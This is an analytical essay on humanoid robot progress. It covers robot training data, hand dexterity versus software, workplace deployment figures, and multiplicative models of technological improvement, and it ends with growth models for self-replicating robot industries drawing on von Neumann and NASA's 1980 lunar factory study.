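Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the shortage is in the AI. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need video paired with movement commands, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of it. At that pace, he says, collecting a dataset to match ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

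That is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the pace of data collection can change. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Musk's planned academy of 10,000 to 30,000 practising robots could get there in three to ten years if they all worked day and night. But a year of robots repeating similar movements is less useful than a year of varied text, so counting hours probably makes the gap look easier to close than it is.

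Neither simulation nor online video works well yet for teaching robots to handle objects, according to Goldberg. Simulation is good enough to teach a robot to walk or do a backflip, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't reliably recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Musk's plan to use real robots to correct the simulation would directly address the modelling problem, if it works.

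If Goldberg is right, the example robot's score of 100 for AI is misleading. The robot might deserve 100 for planning and 5 for controlling its fingers. A single score for AI hides that difference, so the robot's weakest ability could be part of the factor that appears strongest. Progress on language models would then be weak evidence of progress on robots.

Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. In the meantime, he recommends combining it with conventional engineering to make robots that are useful at one job and collect data while they do it. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in. Warehouses use them anyway, presumably because a dropped package costs little. So the reliability a buyer needs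 varies a great deal from job to job, and some jobs don't need anything like a human hand.

### Can software make up for a simple hand?

The best evidence for substitution comes from Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots and so has a commercial reason to stress software. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, the company's Karol Hausman agreed that robot hands have become much better but said this doesn't address the bottleneck. He thinks robots with simple grippers could already have been chopping vegetables or cooking.

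In December 2025, his company, Physical Intelligence, tried harder tasks from a Robot Olympics proposed by Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks. These are household tasks at bronze, silver and gold levels, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Brooks had cited them as things that any eight-year-old can do and humanoids can't. Physical Intelligence reports that it found initial solutions to gold-level tasks in three of the five categories and silver-level tasks in the other two. It fine-tuned its latest model, which means it gave an already trained model extra training for a specific purpose, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data.

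Nine hours is far less than 100,000 years, but it leaves out the large amount of other data the model had already learned from. The company also says its robots often didn't perform these tasks consistently. The two gold-level tasks it missed were physically impossible for its robot, although a metal tool would have made one of them possible. Software therefore made up for a limited body on some tasks but not on others. A robot may not have a single σ. It could be high for folding a towel, where a pinch is enough, and zero for a task where the gripper doesn't fit.

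A more direct test is to improve the AI and keep the body the same. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence did roughly this in November 2025, using a training method in which robots learn from their own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of their hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. If the hand had been a strict weakest link in those tasks, better software would not have improved the results. But the result doesn't confirm Musk's product formula, since nobody knows by what factor the AI improved.

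One could also keep the same robot body and replace the AI with a person. If a skilled remote operator can do a job well with simple grippers, the grippers are good enough for that job. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the fault could lie with the controls rather than the robot. Holson notes that operators usually can't feel forces through the controls and can do little more with a robot's fingers than open and close them.

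The jobs most likely to create demand soon may not need better hands. Denain and Rivière name logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing as work that doesn't require full dexterity. In that case, poor hands would limit how many jobs a robot can do rather than how useful it is in the jobs it can do. Better AI would then have its full benefit at first, and less as robots ran out of jobs that don't require full dexterity.

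### What robots manage at work

Most numbers from real workplaces come from the companies that make the robots or their software. The most detailed are in Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which covers an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's second-generation humanoid picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. It had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres in about two seconds. Figure reports that it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

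The total is equivalent to one robot working for 25 weeks. At three parts per load, that is about one load every 150 seconds, while the job required a cycle of 84 seconds. The running time may include waiting for the line or early testing, so this doesn't prove that the robot was slow.

Figure aimed for correct placement in more than 99% of loads and for no human interventions during a shift. Assembly Magazine noted that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets. A robot could meet the first target and still miss the second on most shifts. A ten-hour shift at 24 loads an hour has 240 loads. If a robot had a 99% chance of placing each load correctly and needed a person after every error, it would need help in about 91% of shifts.

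The forearm, which has to fit three degrees of freedom into a small space without overheating, failed most often. This is consistent with Musk's view of where the difficulty lies, but Figure doesn't say how often each component failed, and it reports few hardware failures overall. To deal with the forearm problem, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next model, so ordinary redesign could address at least this weakness.

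RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports Physical Intelligence's figures for two customers' robots, which ran learned software over long periods. At a laundry, a robot from Weave Robotics worked without human help 92% of the time, and in a warehouse a robot from Ultra Robotics packed 165 items an hour. The laundry robot needed help for about five minutes in every hour, so one person could look after at most 12 such robots, and fewer in practice because two will sometimes need help at once. At that level, supervision probably no longer uses up all the value. In Physical Intelligence's own account, one partner says that each new version of the software has clearly improved speed and reliability, and that its remote intervention team now gets less tired.

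Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech, estimated that its Walker S2 robot is 30–50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). Someone also has to change the robot's hand when it moves to a different task. Better planning would not remove that chore, and UBTech hoped to develop a multifunctional hand during 2026.

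Even 30–50% could be useful, because a robot working around the clock at that rate would do the work of 0.9 to 1.5 people on eight-hour shifts. UBTech's target is 80% by 2027, which Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, considers feasible. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis is more sceptical. He says many deployments are still demonstrations or proofs of concept, and most humanoids in China are in government-sponsored research centres.

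China Daily (2025) reports that UBTech's earlier Walker S Lite was 20% as efficient as human workers when it moved materials at a Geely car factory in July 2024. By January 2026, 18 months later, the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person. That rise corresponds to a doubling time of 14 to 31 months. If productivity had doubled every seven months, as usefulness does in the worked example with Forethought's rates, the Walker S2 would already have been slightly more productive than a person. The comparison is loose, because the two figures come from different robots doing different tasks, and some of the progress in the worked example would show up as a lower price rather than faster work.

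## Has other technology improved as a product of factors?

Humanoids have not worked long enough to show which formula fits their progress. Some older technologies have decades of records, and researchers have tried to split their progress into factors that multiply. This worked well for software that solves planning problems, less well for AI training, and only partly for solar panels.

### Better algorithms times faster machines

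Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies every nutrient. An early version of the diet problem, with 77 variables, took 120 working days to solve by hand. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, measured how much faster the commercial program CPLEX became at solving linear programs between 1988 and 2004. Better algorithms made it about 3,300 times faster and better machines about 1,600 times faster, which multiply to a speedup of 5,280,000 times. Speed doubled every 16 months from algorithms alone, every 18 months from machines alone, and every 8.6 months from both.

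The factors multiply because the time a problem takes is the number of operations the algorithm needs divided by the number the machine does per second. Doubling the machine's speed or halving the number of operations therefore halves the time, regardless of the other factor. This is true as long as the number of operations doesn't depend on the machine.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues repeated the exercise for the next two decades in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). To measure the hardware gain separately, they ran an old version of CPLEX on a Pentium III and on a modern processor. The modern processor was about 20 times faster on average, with gains of 16 to 47 times on individual problems. Algorithms had improved about ninefold for linear programs and about 50-fold for mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Multiplying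 these by the average hardware gain gives combined speedups of about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs.

Yet Koch and colleagues warn that the two sources of progress are hard to separate. To check that the two factors really multiply, you would need to test all four combinations of old and new software and machines, but new software won't run on the old machine at all. Old software runs on the new machine but can't use its parallel cores or most of its memory. An algorithm's value can also depend on the hardware. Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez, in *Using GPUs to Solve LPs*, attribute recent interest in one method for linear programs to how well it suits graphics processors.

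Multiplying many small gains can also give a very different answer from measuring the total. Bixby ran twelve successive versions of CPLEX on the same kind of machine, compared each with the one before on up to 1,892 mixed-integer problems, and multiplied the average gains to get a factor of over 29,000. Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of those versions, cited by Koch and colleagues, gave a factor of only 68. Much of the gap probably comes from the time limit of about eight hours. The oldest version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit, and a direct comparison leaves out the extra time it would have needed for the rest. The factor of 68 is therefore too low, but nobody has measured a gain of 29,000 directly.

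The factors didn't improve at a steady rate. More than half of the doublings before 2004 came from algorithms, but Bixby saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms for linear programs between 2004 and 2012.

### AI training and the trouble with scale

AI researchers use a similar product called effective compute, which is the physical computation used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Training computation grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 220-billion-fold.

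Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000 came from. They took a small modern language model, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The largest reduction came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together, the changes they tested came to a factor of 7.9 at small scale. The total was still below 100 after they added published estimates for some changes they hadn't tested.

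They found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. When they compared the two designs at a higher level of performance, which takes more computation to reach, the factor rose from 7.9 to 29. Extrapolating to the computation used for notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. They attribute 88% of that gain, measured in doublings, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose value depends on scale.

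The dependence on scale is visible in the exponents. In their experiments, the part of a model's error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the transformer, where C is the computation used. Giving a transformer ten times as much computation therefore reduces this error by the same factor as giving an LSTM 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much. The additional chips and the better algorithm both contribute to that 24, but there is no unique way to divide it between them.

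Measured algorithmic progress can depend on which algorithm is used as the reference. Suppose a company switches to transformers and then does nothing for five years except buy more chips. Its algorithmic efficiency rises every year relative to an LSTM but stays flat relative to its own first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year against one reference and zero against another. The effects of algorithms and computation are also hard to separate in historical data, because training computation for notable models grew about fourfold a year while the algorithms were changing, so newer algorithms usually had more computation behind them.

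Even at one scale, the improvements didn't multiply. The product of the gains measured one at a time was 21.7, but together the improvements gave a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T. Removing a part from a system built around it makes the part look more valuable than it was when first added.

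Their estimate for 2023 is uncertain because their largest models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), a tiny fraction of the number in leading models. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. They also didn't test better training data.

Gains that depend on scale can still grow exponentially, because if computation grows exponentially, computation raised to the power 1.39 does too, at a faster rate. Musk's formula could account for this with a larger exponent on chips, but the factors would then no longer be independent. In the worked example with Forethought's rates, algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every year after chips stopped improving. If much of that progress requires ever more computation, it would slow down too, unless companies compensated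 by buying more chips.

### Solar panels: a product wrapped around a sum

Solar modules are physical objects that factories make from purchased materials, so they resemble robots more than software does. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, studied how their cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They began by writing down what determines the cost. Simplified, their equation is

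cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power × yield)

where the three costs are per module, power is the module's output in watts, and yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. Plant costs include labour, electricity and equipment.

Efficiency, the share of sunlight a module turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 15.2%, and yield rose from 75% to 95%. Both apply to the whole cost, so their effects multiply, to a factor of 1.9 × 1.27 = 2.4. The rest of the 27-fold total improvement, a factor of about 11, came from making each square metre more cheaply. The cost of a square metre is a sum of separate costs. Silicon made up 37% of the cost in 1980, so even free silicon would have reduced the cost by only 37%, while doubling efficiency would have halved it.

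Kavlak and colleagues then divided the fall in cost among its causes, using logarithms to handle simultaneous changes. Efficiency accounts for 23% of the fall, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21%, and larger factories for 11%. Larger factories contributed 8% of the fall before 2001 and 36% afterwards. An earlier study by Nemet used a different equation and attributed 46% of the fall before 2001 to larger factories, so the shares depend a good deal on the equation.

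Writing the equation first also helps avoid double counting. The silicon used per watt falls both when wafers get thinner and when modules get more efficient, so treating silicon per watt and efficiency as separate causes would count part of the efficiency gain twice.

### Amdahl's law

Time adds up in the same way as cost. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the result of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

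S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Bixby describes a case of this in linear programming. The barrier algorithm, often the fastest for large problems, can divide its work among many processor cores. It finishes with a step called crossover, which has to run in sequence, so crossover's share of the total time grows as the rest gets faster. Suppose the main part takes 90 minutes and crossover takes 10. If the main part becomes ten times faster, the job takes 19 minutes instead of 100, and crossover accounts for more than half of those 19 minutes. Even with infinitely many cores, the job would still take 10 minutes.

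A robot that spends two seconds deciding how to pick up a part and eight seconds moving it has a similar problem. Chips ten times as fast would shorten the job from 10 seconds to 8.2, and infinitely fast chips to 8. Because the times add, the general formula from the last section applies, with σ = 0.5 and each factor weighted by its share of the time. Better AI, though, could also reduce the eight seconds of movement by finding a shorter path for the arm or avoiding a second attempt.

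### Wright's law and Moore's law

The cost of solar modules fell by about 9% a year from 1980 to 2001 and by about 11% a year from 2001 to 2012. That is close to an exponential decline, even though most of it came from costs that are added together. A smooth exponential trend is therefore weak evidence that a technology's factors multiply. Two well-known laws describe such trends without splitting them into factors.

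Wright's law relates a product's cost to y, the total number of units ever made. Cost falls in proportion to y^(−w), so each doubling of y reduces cost by the same percentage. For solar modules that was about 20%, which corresponds to w = 0.32. Theodore Wright found the pattern in aircraft in 1936. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he looked only at improved manufacturing of fixed designs, but the law often fits successive designs too. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into space has fallen by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload launched, or about 21% per doubling.

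Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip. Its general form is that cost falls by the same percentage every year, however much anyone produces.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with the later data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, so a three-factor formula fitted to a few years of robot data may also forecast badly.

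Nagy and colleagues explain the near tie with an observation by Sahal. In most of the 62 technologies, production grew roughly exponentially. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year while total production doubles every two years. Its cost then falls by 19% per doubling, so it fits Wright's law perfectly, whether or not production caused the decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and when one law overpredicted, the other usually did too.

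If production suddenly sped up, the two laws would give different predictions. If total production of the same product began to double every six months, Moore's law would still predict a 10% fall in price each year, while Wright's law would predict 34%. The difference matters for humanoids because under Wright's law robots that build robots would also make robots cheaper, whereas under Moore's law the price would fall on the same schedule without them. The data on the 62 technologies provide little evidence about such a sudden change.

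Forecasts from either law also quickly become imprecise. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. Their expected range was 3 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, a factor of four, and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030, a factor of 27.

### Why complicated designs improve more slowly

Neither law explains why some technologies improve much faster than others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation based on how many parts a designer has to change at once. In its model, a technology's cost is the sum of the costs of its many components. Changing one component affects d components, including itself. At each step, an inventor picks a component at random and draws new random costs for the d components it affects. The inventor keeps the change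 only if the total cost of those components falls.

Suppose costs can be anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and every component has reached 0.1. If d = 1, one attempt in ten finds something cheaper. If d = 3, three new costs have to add up to less than 0.3, which happens in only about one attempt in 220. Improvements therefore become rare much sooner when components depend on one another. McNerney and colleagues show that in the long run cost falls in proportion to

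t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Halving the cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts. With γ = 1, that is twice as many when d = 1, eight times as many when d = 3, and 64 times as many when d = 6.

This has the same form as Wright's law if the number of attempts grows in step with production. Progress can also be exponential, since cost halves every d years if the number of attempts doubles every year and γ = 1. The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate, so a robot won't necessarily improve slowly just because it has thousands of parts.

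When components differ in how much they depend on one another, the slowest to improve determines the long-run rate of improvement. The others get cheaper until the slow one makes up nearly all the cost. So although this model adds the components' costs, its result eventually resembles that of the weakest-link model. If there is only one bottleneck, costs tend to stall for long periods and then drop suddenly. Brooks says the two-fingered gripper has been standard since the 1960s. That could be a stall of this kind, in which case a good hand might arrive suddenly.

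Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction on 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. To estimate how much each technology's components interact, they counted words in its patents such as "prevent" and "undesirable", which often indicate that one part causes trouble for another. Technologies with fewer such words in their patents tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56. That accounts for about a third of the variation in rates, which is respectable for such a crude measure.

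They also report the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument for why chips have fewer such interactions than machines. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can isolate the parts from one another. A machine handles much more power, so its parts have to match one another, and they produce side effects such as heat. Limits on weight and space also force one part to do several jobs.

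A humanoid has all these problems. A stronger finger motor produces more heat in the forearm and adds weight at the end of the arm, so the shoulder needs a stronger motor, which drains the battery faster. Under the model, E should therefore grow more slowly than C, even if engineers try equally hard to improve both. Engineers can reduce this disadvantage by making parts less dependent on one another. Figure's decision to remove a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist is probably an example. The inventor in the model also searches blindly, and McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do better. AI that tested thousands of hand designs in simulation would also increase the number of attempts, if the simulation was accurate enough.

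### Where a humanoid's factors would multiply

Multiplication worked for solvers because machine speed and algorithmic efficiency each applied to the whole job, and because speed has a true zero. For a humanoid, an equation like the one for solar modules shows where the same is true:

cost per task = (robot + supervision + energy and repairs) / (attempts per hour × success rate)

where the costs are per hour. Suppose the robot costs $6 an hour, its share of a supervisor $3, and energy and repairs $1. If it makes 20 attempts an hour and 80% succeed, each finished task costs $10/16, or about 63 cents. Doubling its speed halves that to 31 cents. Halving the cost of the robot instead saves only $3 of the $10 and reduces the cost per task to 44 cents.

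Speed and success rate multiply, but they aren't Musk's factors. Better AI could improve both and also reduce supervision. Faster chips shorten only the time the robot spends computing during each attempt. A better hand could raise both the success rate and the robot's price.

Musk's factors are also unlikely to be independent, since new software may need a faster chip and a new hand may need new training data. For solar systems, *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* recommends modelling such interactions before judging whether an innovation will help overall. Testing for them should be easier with robots than it was with solvers, as long as the new software still runs on the old chip. An engineer could then run the old and new software on both the old and new chips in the same body, and compare how many tasks the robot finishes per hour with each of the four combinations.

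## When do robots that build robots grow exponentially?

How useful each robot becomes leaves open how many robots there will be. To look at the number alone, suppose that engineers freeze the design and that robots supply everything a new robot needs. They mine the ore, refine the metals, make the parts and run the power stations, and ore and sunlight never run short. If each robot's work adds g new robots a year, then

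dN/dt = gN

where N is the number of robots and dN/dt is how fast that number rises. The solution is N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g years. With g = 1 the robots double every eight months, and with g = 0.1 every seven years.

The growth is exponential because g stays constant as the number of robots increases. This requires each robot to add new ones as fast when there are a billion robots as when there are a thousand.

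### Payback time and doubling time

A robot's payback time is how long it needs to do as much work as went into making it. In this model that is 1/g, or one year if g is 1. At that rate, the number of robots doubles in eight months rather than twelve because the new ones start building more robots before the year is over.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published version of NASA's 1980 study, considers a lunar factory that can copy itself in a year. If each factory works only on its own copy, the number of factories doubles every year. If all the factories work together, they finish each new one sooner, and the number grows about 2.7-fold a year. After ten years, the study's table shows 512 factories in the first case and 12,367 in the second. The study also projects an output of about 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly all of human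 industry's output at the time, but this assumes that the factories work together. If each works only on its own copy, the output is 13 million tonnes a year.

Helpers can't always speed things up, because some steps take a minimum time however many robots there are. If L years pass between doing the work and the new robot starting its own, the growth rate r satisfies

r = g × e^(−rL)

With g = 1 and a delay of one year, r is 0.57 and the doubling time is about 15 months. So a payback time of one year can mean doubling every eight months or every 15 months, depending on the delay. Forethought uses payback time as the doubling time in its rough estimates, which is a reasonable compromise.

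Robots also wear out. If a fraction δ of them fails each year, the average working life is 1/δ years and the number of robots grows at a rate of g − δ. Growth therefore requires g to be larger than δ, so each robot must build more than one robot in its working life. Suppose each robot builds half a robot a year. If robots last five years on average, each builds 2.5 robots, and the number doubles every 2.3 years, compared with every 1.4 years if none failed. If they last two years, each builds exactly one robot and the number stays constant.

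Robots that made only robots would be of little use. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted machines that could do other useful tasks as well as reproduce. But that other work slows growth. If a share s of the robots' work goes into making robots, the growth rate is sg − δ. In the example with a five-year life, at least 40% of their work has to go into making robots to keep their number from shrinking.

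### When robots supply only part of what they need

Closure, written f, is the share of the inputs to a new robot that robots themselves can supply. Suppose the rest comes from a fixed supply of something else, such as skilled workers or imported chips. Economists often describe such a case with the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the inputs can partly replace one another (the elasticity of substitution is 1). Having 1% more robots then raises robot production by f%. If N counts robots in multiples of the starting number,

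dN/dt = g × N^f

N(t) = [1 + (1 − f)gt]^(1/(1−f))

Groth, Koch and Steger study this family of curves in *When economic growth is less than exponential* (2010). They call 1 − f the damping coefficient, because it determines how quickly growth slows. When f is 0.5, the number of robots eventually grows as time squared, and when f is 0.9, as time to the tenth power. The table shows the number of robots as a multiple of the original number, with g = 1 and no wear.

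| Closure f | After 10 years | After 20 years | Form of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 21 | linear |
| 0.5 | 36 | 121 | time squared |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 59,000 | time to the 10th power |
| 0.99 | 13,800 | 83 million | time to the 100th power |
| 1 | 22,000 | 485 million | exponential |

At 90% closure, growth is very fast but keeps slowing. After ten years, 1,024 times as many robots share the same outside input, so each makes new robots at half the original rate. The slowdown would be hard to notice early on. After two years, there would be 6.2 times as many robots at 90% closure and 7.4 times as many at full closure, and a small error in g could easily explain the difference. A few years of rapid growth would therefore be weak evidence of full closure.

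If robots wear out, growth at partial closure eventually stops, because a larger stock needs more replacements while each robot makes fewer new ones. The number of robots levels off at (g/δ)^(1/(1−f)) times its starting value. If g is 1 and robots last five years, that limit is 25 times the starting number at 50% closure and 9.8 million times at 90%. At 90% closure, the robots would have reached only about 3% of the limit after 50 years, so it may hardly matter.

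Partial closure limits growth much more if nothing can replace the outside input. Suppose every robot needs one imported chip and suppliers deliver a million a year. The robots multiply exponentially until they can make a million new ones a year, and production then stays at that rate. If they last five years, their number levels off at five million. Raising closure from 50% to 99% doesn't raise this limit if the chip is in the remaining 1%.

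If the supply of an outside input, such as chips or skilled workers, grows by 3% a year, the number of robots eventually grows by 3% a year too, doubling every 23 years. In the Cobb-Douglas case, robots may multiply much faster at first, but their growth slows towards 3% as they become plentiful relative to the outside input. Without learning, lasting exponential growth therefore requires either full closure or an outside input that itself grows exponentially.

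Full closure may still not be the best first goal. An industry with 90% closure and g = 1 grows 1,024-fold in ten years, while one with full closure but only g = 0.5, because it has to make awkward parts for itself, grows 148-fold. The fully closed industry takes about 25 years from the start to catch up, by which time both have grown more than 250,000-fold. For Musk's forecast of a billion robots within a decade, the speed of the loop could matter more than whether it closes completely.

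### When learning speeds up the loop

Producers usually get better with practice, as Wright's law describes. Suppose productivity rises in proportion to the number of robots raised to the power p. Then

dN/dt = g × N^(f+p)

If f + p equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is more than 1, growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

In the estimates that Forethought collected, costs in the economy as a whole halve every three doublings of production. Three doublings are an eightfold increase, and 8^(1/3) is 2, so p is about 1/3. With full closure and g = 1 at the start, the solution is

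N(t) = 1 / (1 − t/3)³

The first doubling takes 7.4 months, the second 5.9 and the third 4.7. Each takes 79% as long as the one before, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into three years.

There can't be infinitely many robots, so the formula must fail before its result becomes infinite. Groth and colleagues accept such curves only as descriptions of temporary phases, for the same reason. But a temporary phase could make a large difference. After two and a half years, the formula gives 216 times as many robots as at the start, compared with 12 times without learning.

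Learning can also make up for incomplete closure. With p = 1/3, growth is hyperbolic whenever f is above two thirds. Forethought thinks the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, which puts p between 1, where any closure above zero is enough, and 0.2, where f has to exceed 0.8.

These thresholds depend heavily on the formula's assumption that learning also makes the outside input more productive. If robots get better at their own share of the work but each imported chip or human hour contributes no more than before, the exponent is f(1 + p) instead of f + p. With f = 0.7 and p = 1/3, it falls from 1.03 to 0.93, so growth is slower than exponential instead of hyperbolic, even though the robots learn just as quickly. Estimates of p range from 0.2 to 1, so nobody can tell in advance which kind of growth will occur.

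If nothing can replace the outside input, learning removes the limit only if it reduces how much of that input each robot needs. Forethought similarly notes that its calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, and that if one of these gets cheaper more slowly than robots do and has no good substitute, it could hold back the rest.

Learning may also reach a limit. If robots can become at most ten times as easy to make, a fully closed industry eventually returns to exponential growth, at ten times its original rate, while a partly closed one returns to growing as a power of time.

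Exponential growth requires f + p to be exactly 1, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless there were a reason to expect that value. Groth and colleagues cite the economist Bennett McCallum, who argued that such exact values are best treated as approximations to slightly lower ones. For robots, there is a better reason to expect a value of 1 when closure is full and learning has stopped. Doubling everything should double output, because a second complete industry on an identical site should produce as much as the first. But sites are not identical, and miners tend to take the best ore first. A limited stock of good ore acts as an outside input and brings f below 1, even if robots do all the work.

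### Von Neumann's free parts

Von Neumann solved the logical part of machine self-reproduction by assuming perfect supplies. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he imagines a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. A control mechanism makes a constructor build the new machine and then makes a copier duplicate the instructions. It puts the copy into the new machine and releases the machine.

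In von Neumann's design, the instructions describe only A, B and C. They don't have to describe themselves, because B can copy them without interpreting them, as a photocopier copies a page. This answers the objection that a self-reproducing machine must contain a complete description of itself, which must contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann thought another common objection, that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, was true only below a certain level of complexity. Above it, a machine can make others as complex as itself or more so. The extra complexity comes from longer instructions, which somebody or something has to provide.

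But von Neumann's reservoir never runs out and always holds the right parts, so he had shown closure for assembly and assumed it for everything else. How impressive that is depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to complete it. That robot could reproduce easily, but the number of robots would grow only as fast as someone else delivered robots without fuses. A humanoid that only fits the last panel onto another humanoid would be limited in much the same way.

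### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study describes a factory that has no reservoir to draw on, only lunar soil and sunlight. A 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks itself over a year. Mining robots then dig up soil, a chemical plant separates it into elements, and other machines turn those into parts and assemble them. Solar panels provide about 1.7 megawatts. Freitas and Gilbreath assumed a replication time of one year, then checked that the estimated masses were consistent with it. They call the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude estimates.

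They divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory might have all the materials and power it needs but still depend on people on Earth to run it. For parts, they ask whether the factory can make every kind, enough of each, and fast enough. Filling a gap usually means adding another machine, which has parts of its own that something has to make. If each part requires, on average, m further new parts, the total for every original part is

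1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. With m = 0.5 the list doubles in length, with m = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long, and with m = 1 or more it never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath are confident that real machines meet this condition, because the industrial economy already makes all its own machines. They don't have an estimate of m for a small factory.

The study reports that 90–96% closure is attainable, but that range comes from earlier designs for factories that would not copy themselves. The National Space Society describes one such factory, for making solar power satellites. About 7,800 tonnes of the roughly 103,000 tonnes it would produce each year would come from Earth, either because the Moon lacks the material or because the component is too difficult to make in space. Those figures cover only the satellites, not the materials and parts needed to build the factory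 itself.

Freitas and Gilbreath also made their own calculation by comparing the elements in lunar soil with those in the machines. A design that used only 18 elements could get all of them from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A factory that needed the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms. In both cases, though, 2 to 14 kilograms would provide more than 90% of the mass. The last few per cent therefore require by far the most soil, and Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same work, conclude that it may be cheaper to import 5–10% from Earth.

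The study calls these imports "vitamin parts" and suggests they might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A supply of silicon doesn't enable a factory to make chips. These parts are all light for their value, so measuring closure by mass makes it look more complete than it is. In the Cobb-Douglas model, f is a share of cost rather than mass. If imported chips and bearings made up 1% of a robot's mass but 40% of its cost, f would be 0.6, not 0.99. The distinction matters even more on Earth, where transport is cheap and doesn't require a launch.

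Vitamin parts would also limit how long exponential growth could last. Suppose each new factory needs 5 tonnes of parts from Earth and rockets deliver 100 tonnes a year, enough for 20 factories. If the number of factories starts at one and doubles every year, doubling in the sixth year would take 32 new factories. Only 20 can be built, and growth is linear from then on. Halving the imports to 2.5 tonnes per factory delays this by only one year, because demand also doubles every year.

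Freitas and Gilbreath also mention a geometric limit. Taneja and Walsh, who worked on the 1980 study, argued that new factories packed together on flat ground would soon enclose the older ones, leaving only those at the edge with room to expand. The length of the edge grows with the square root of the area, so the limit has the same effect as f = 0.5, and the total grows as time squared. Freitas and Gilbreath reply that transport routes through the factory could keep the inner parts supplied, which could let exponential growth continue for longer.

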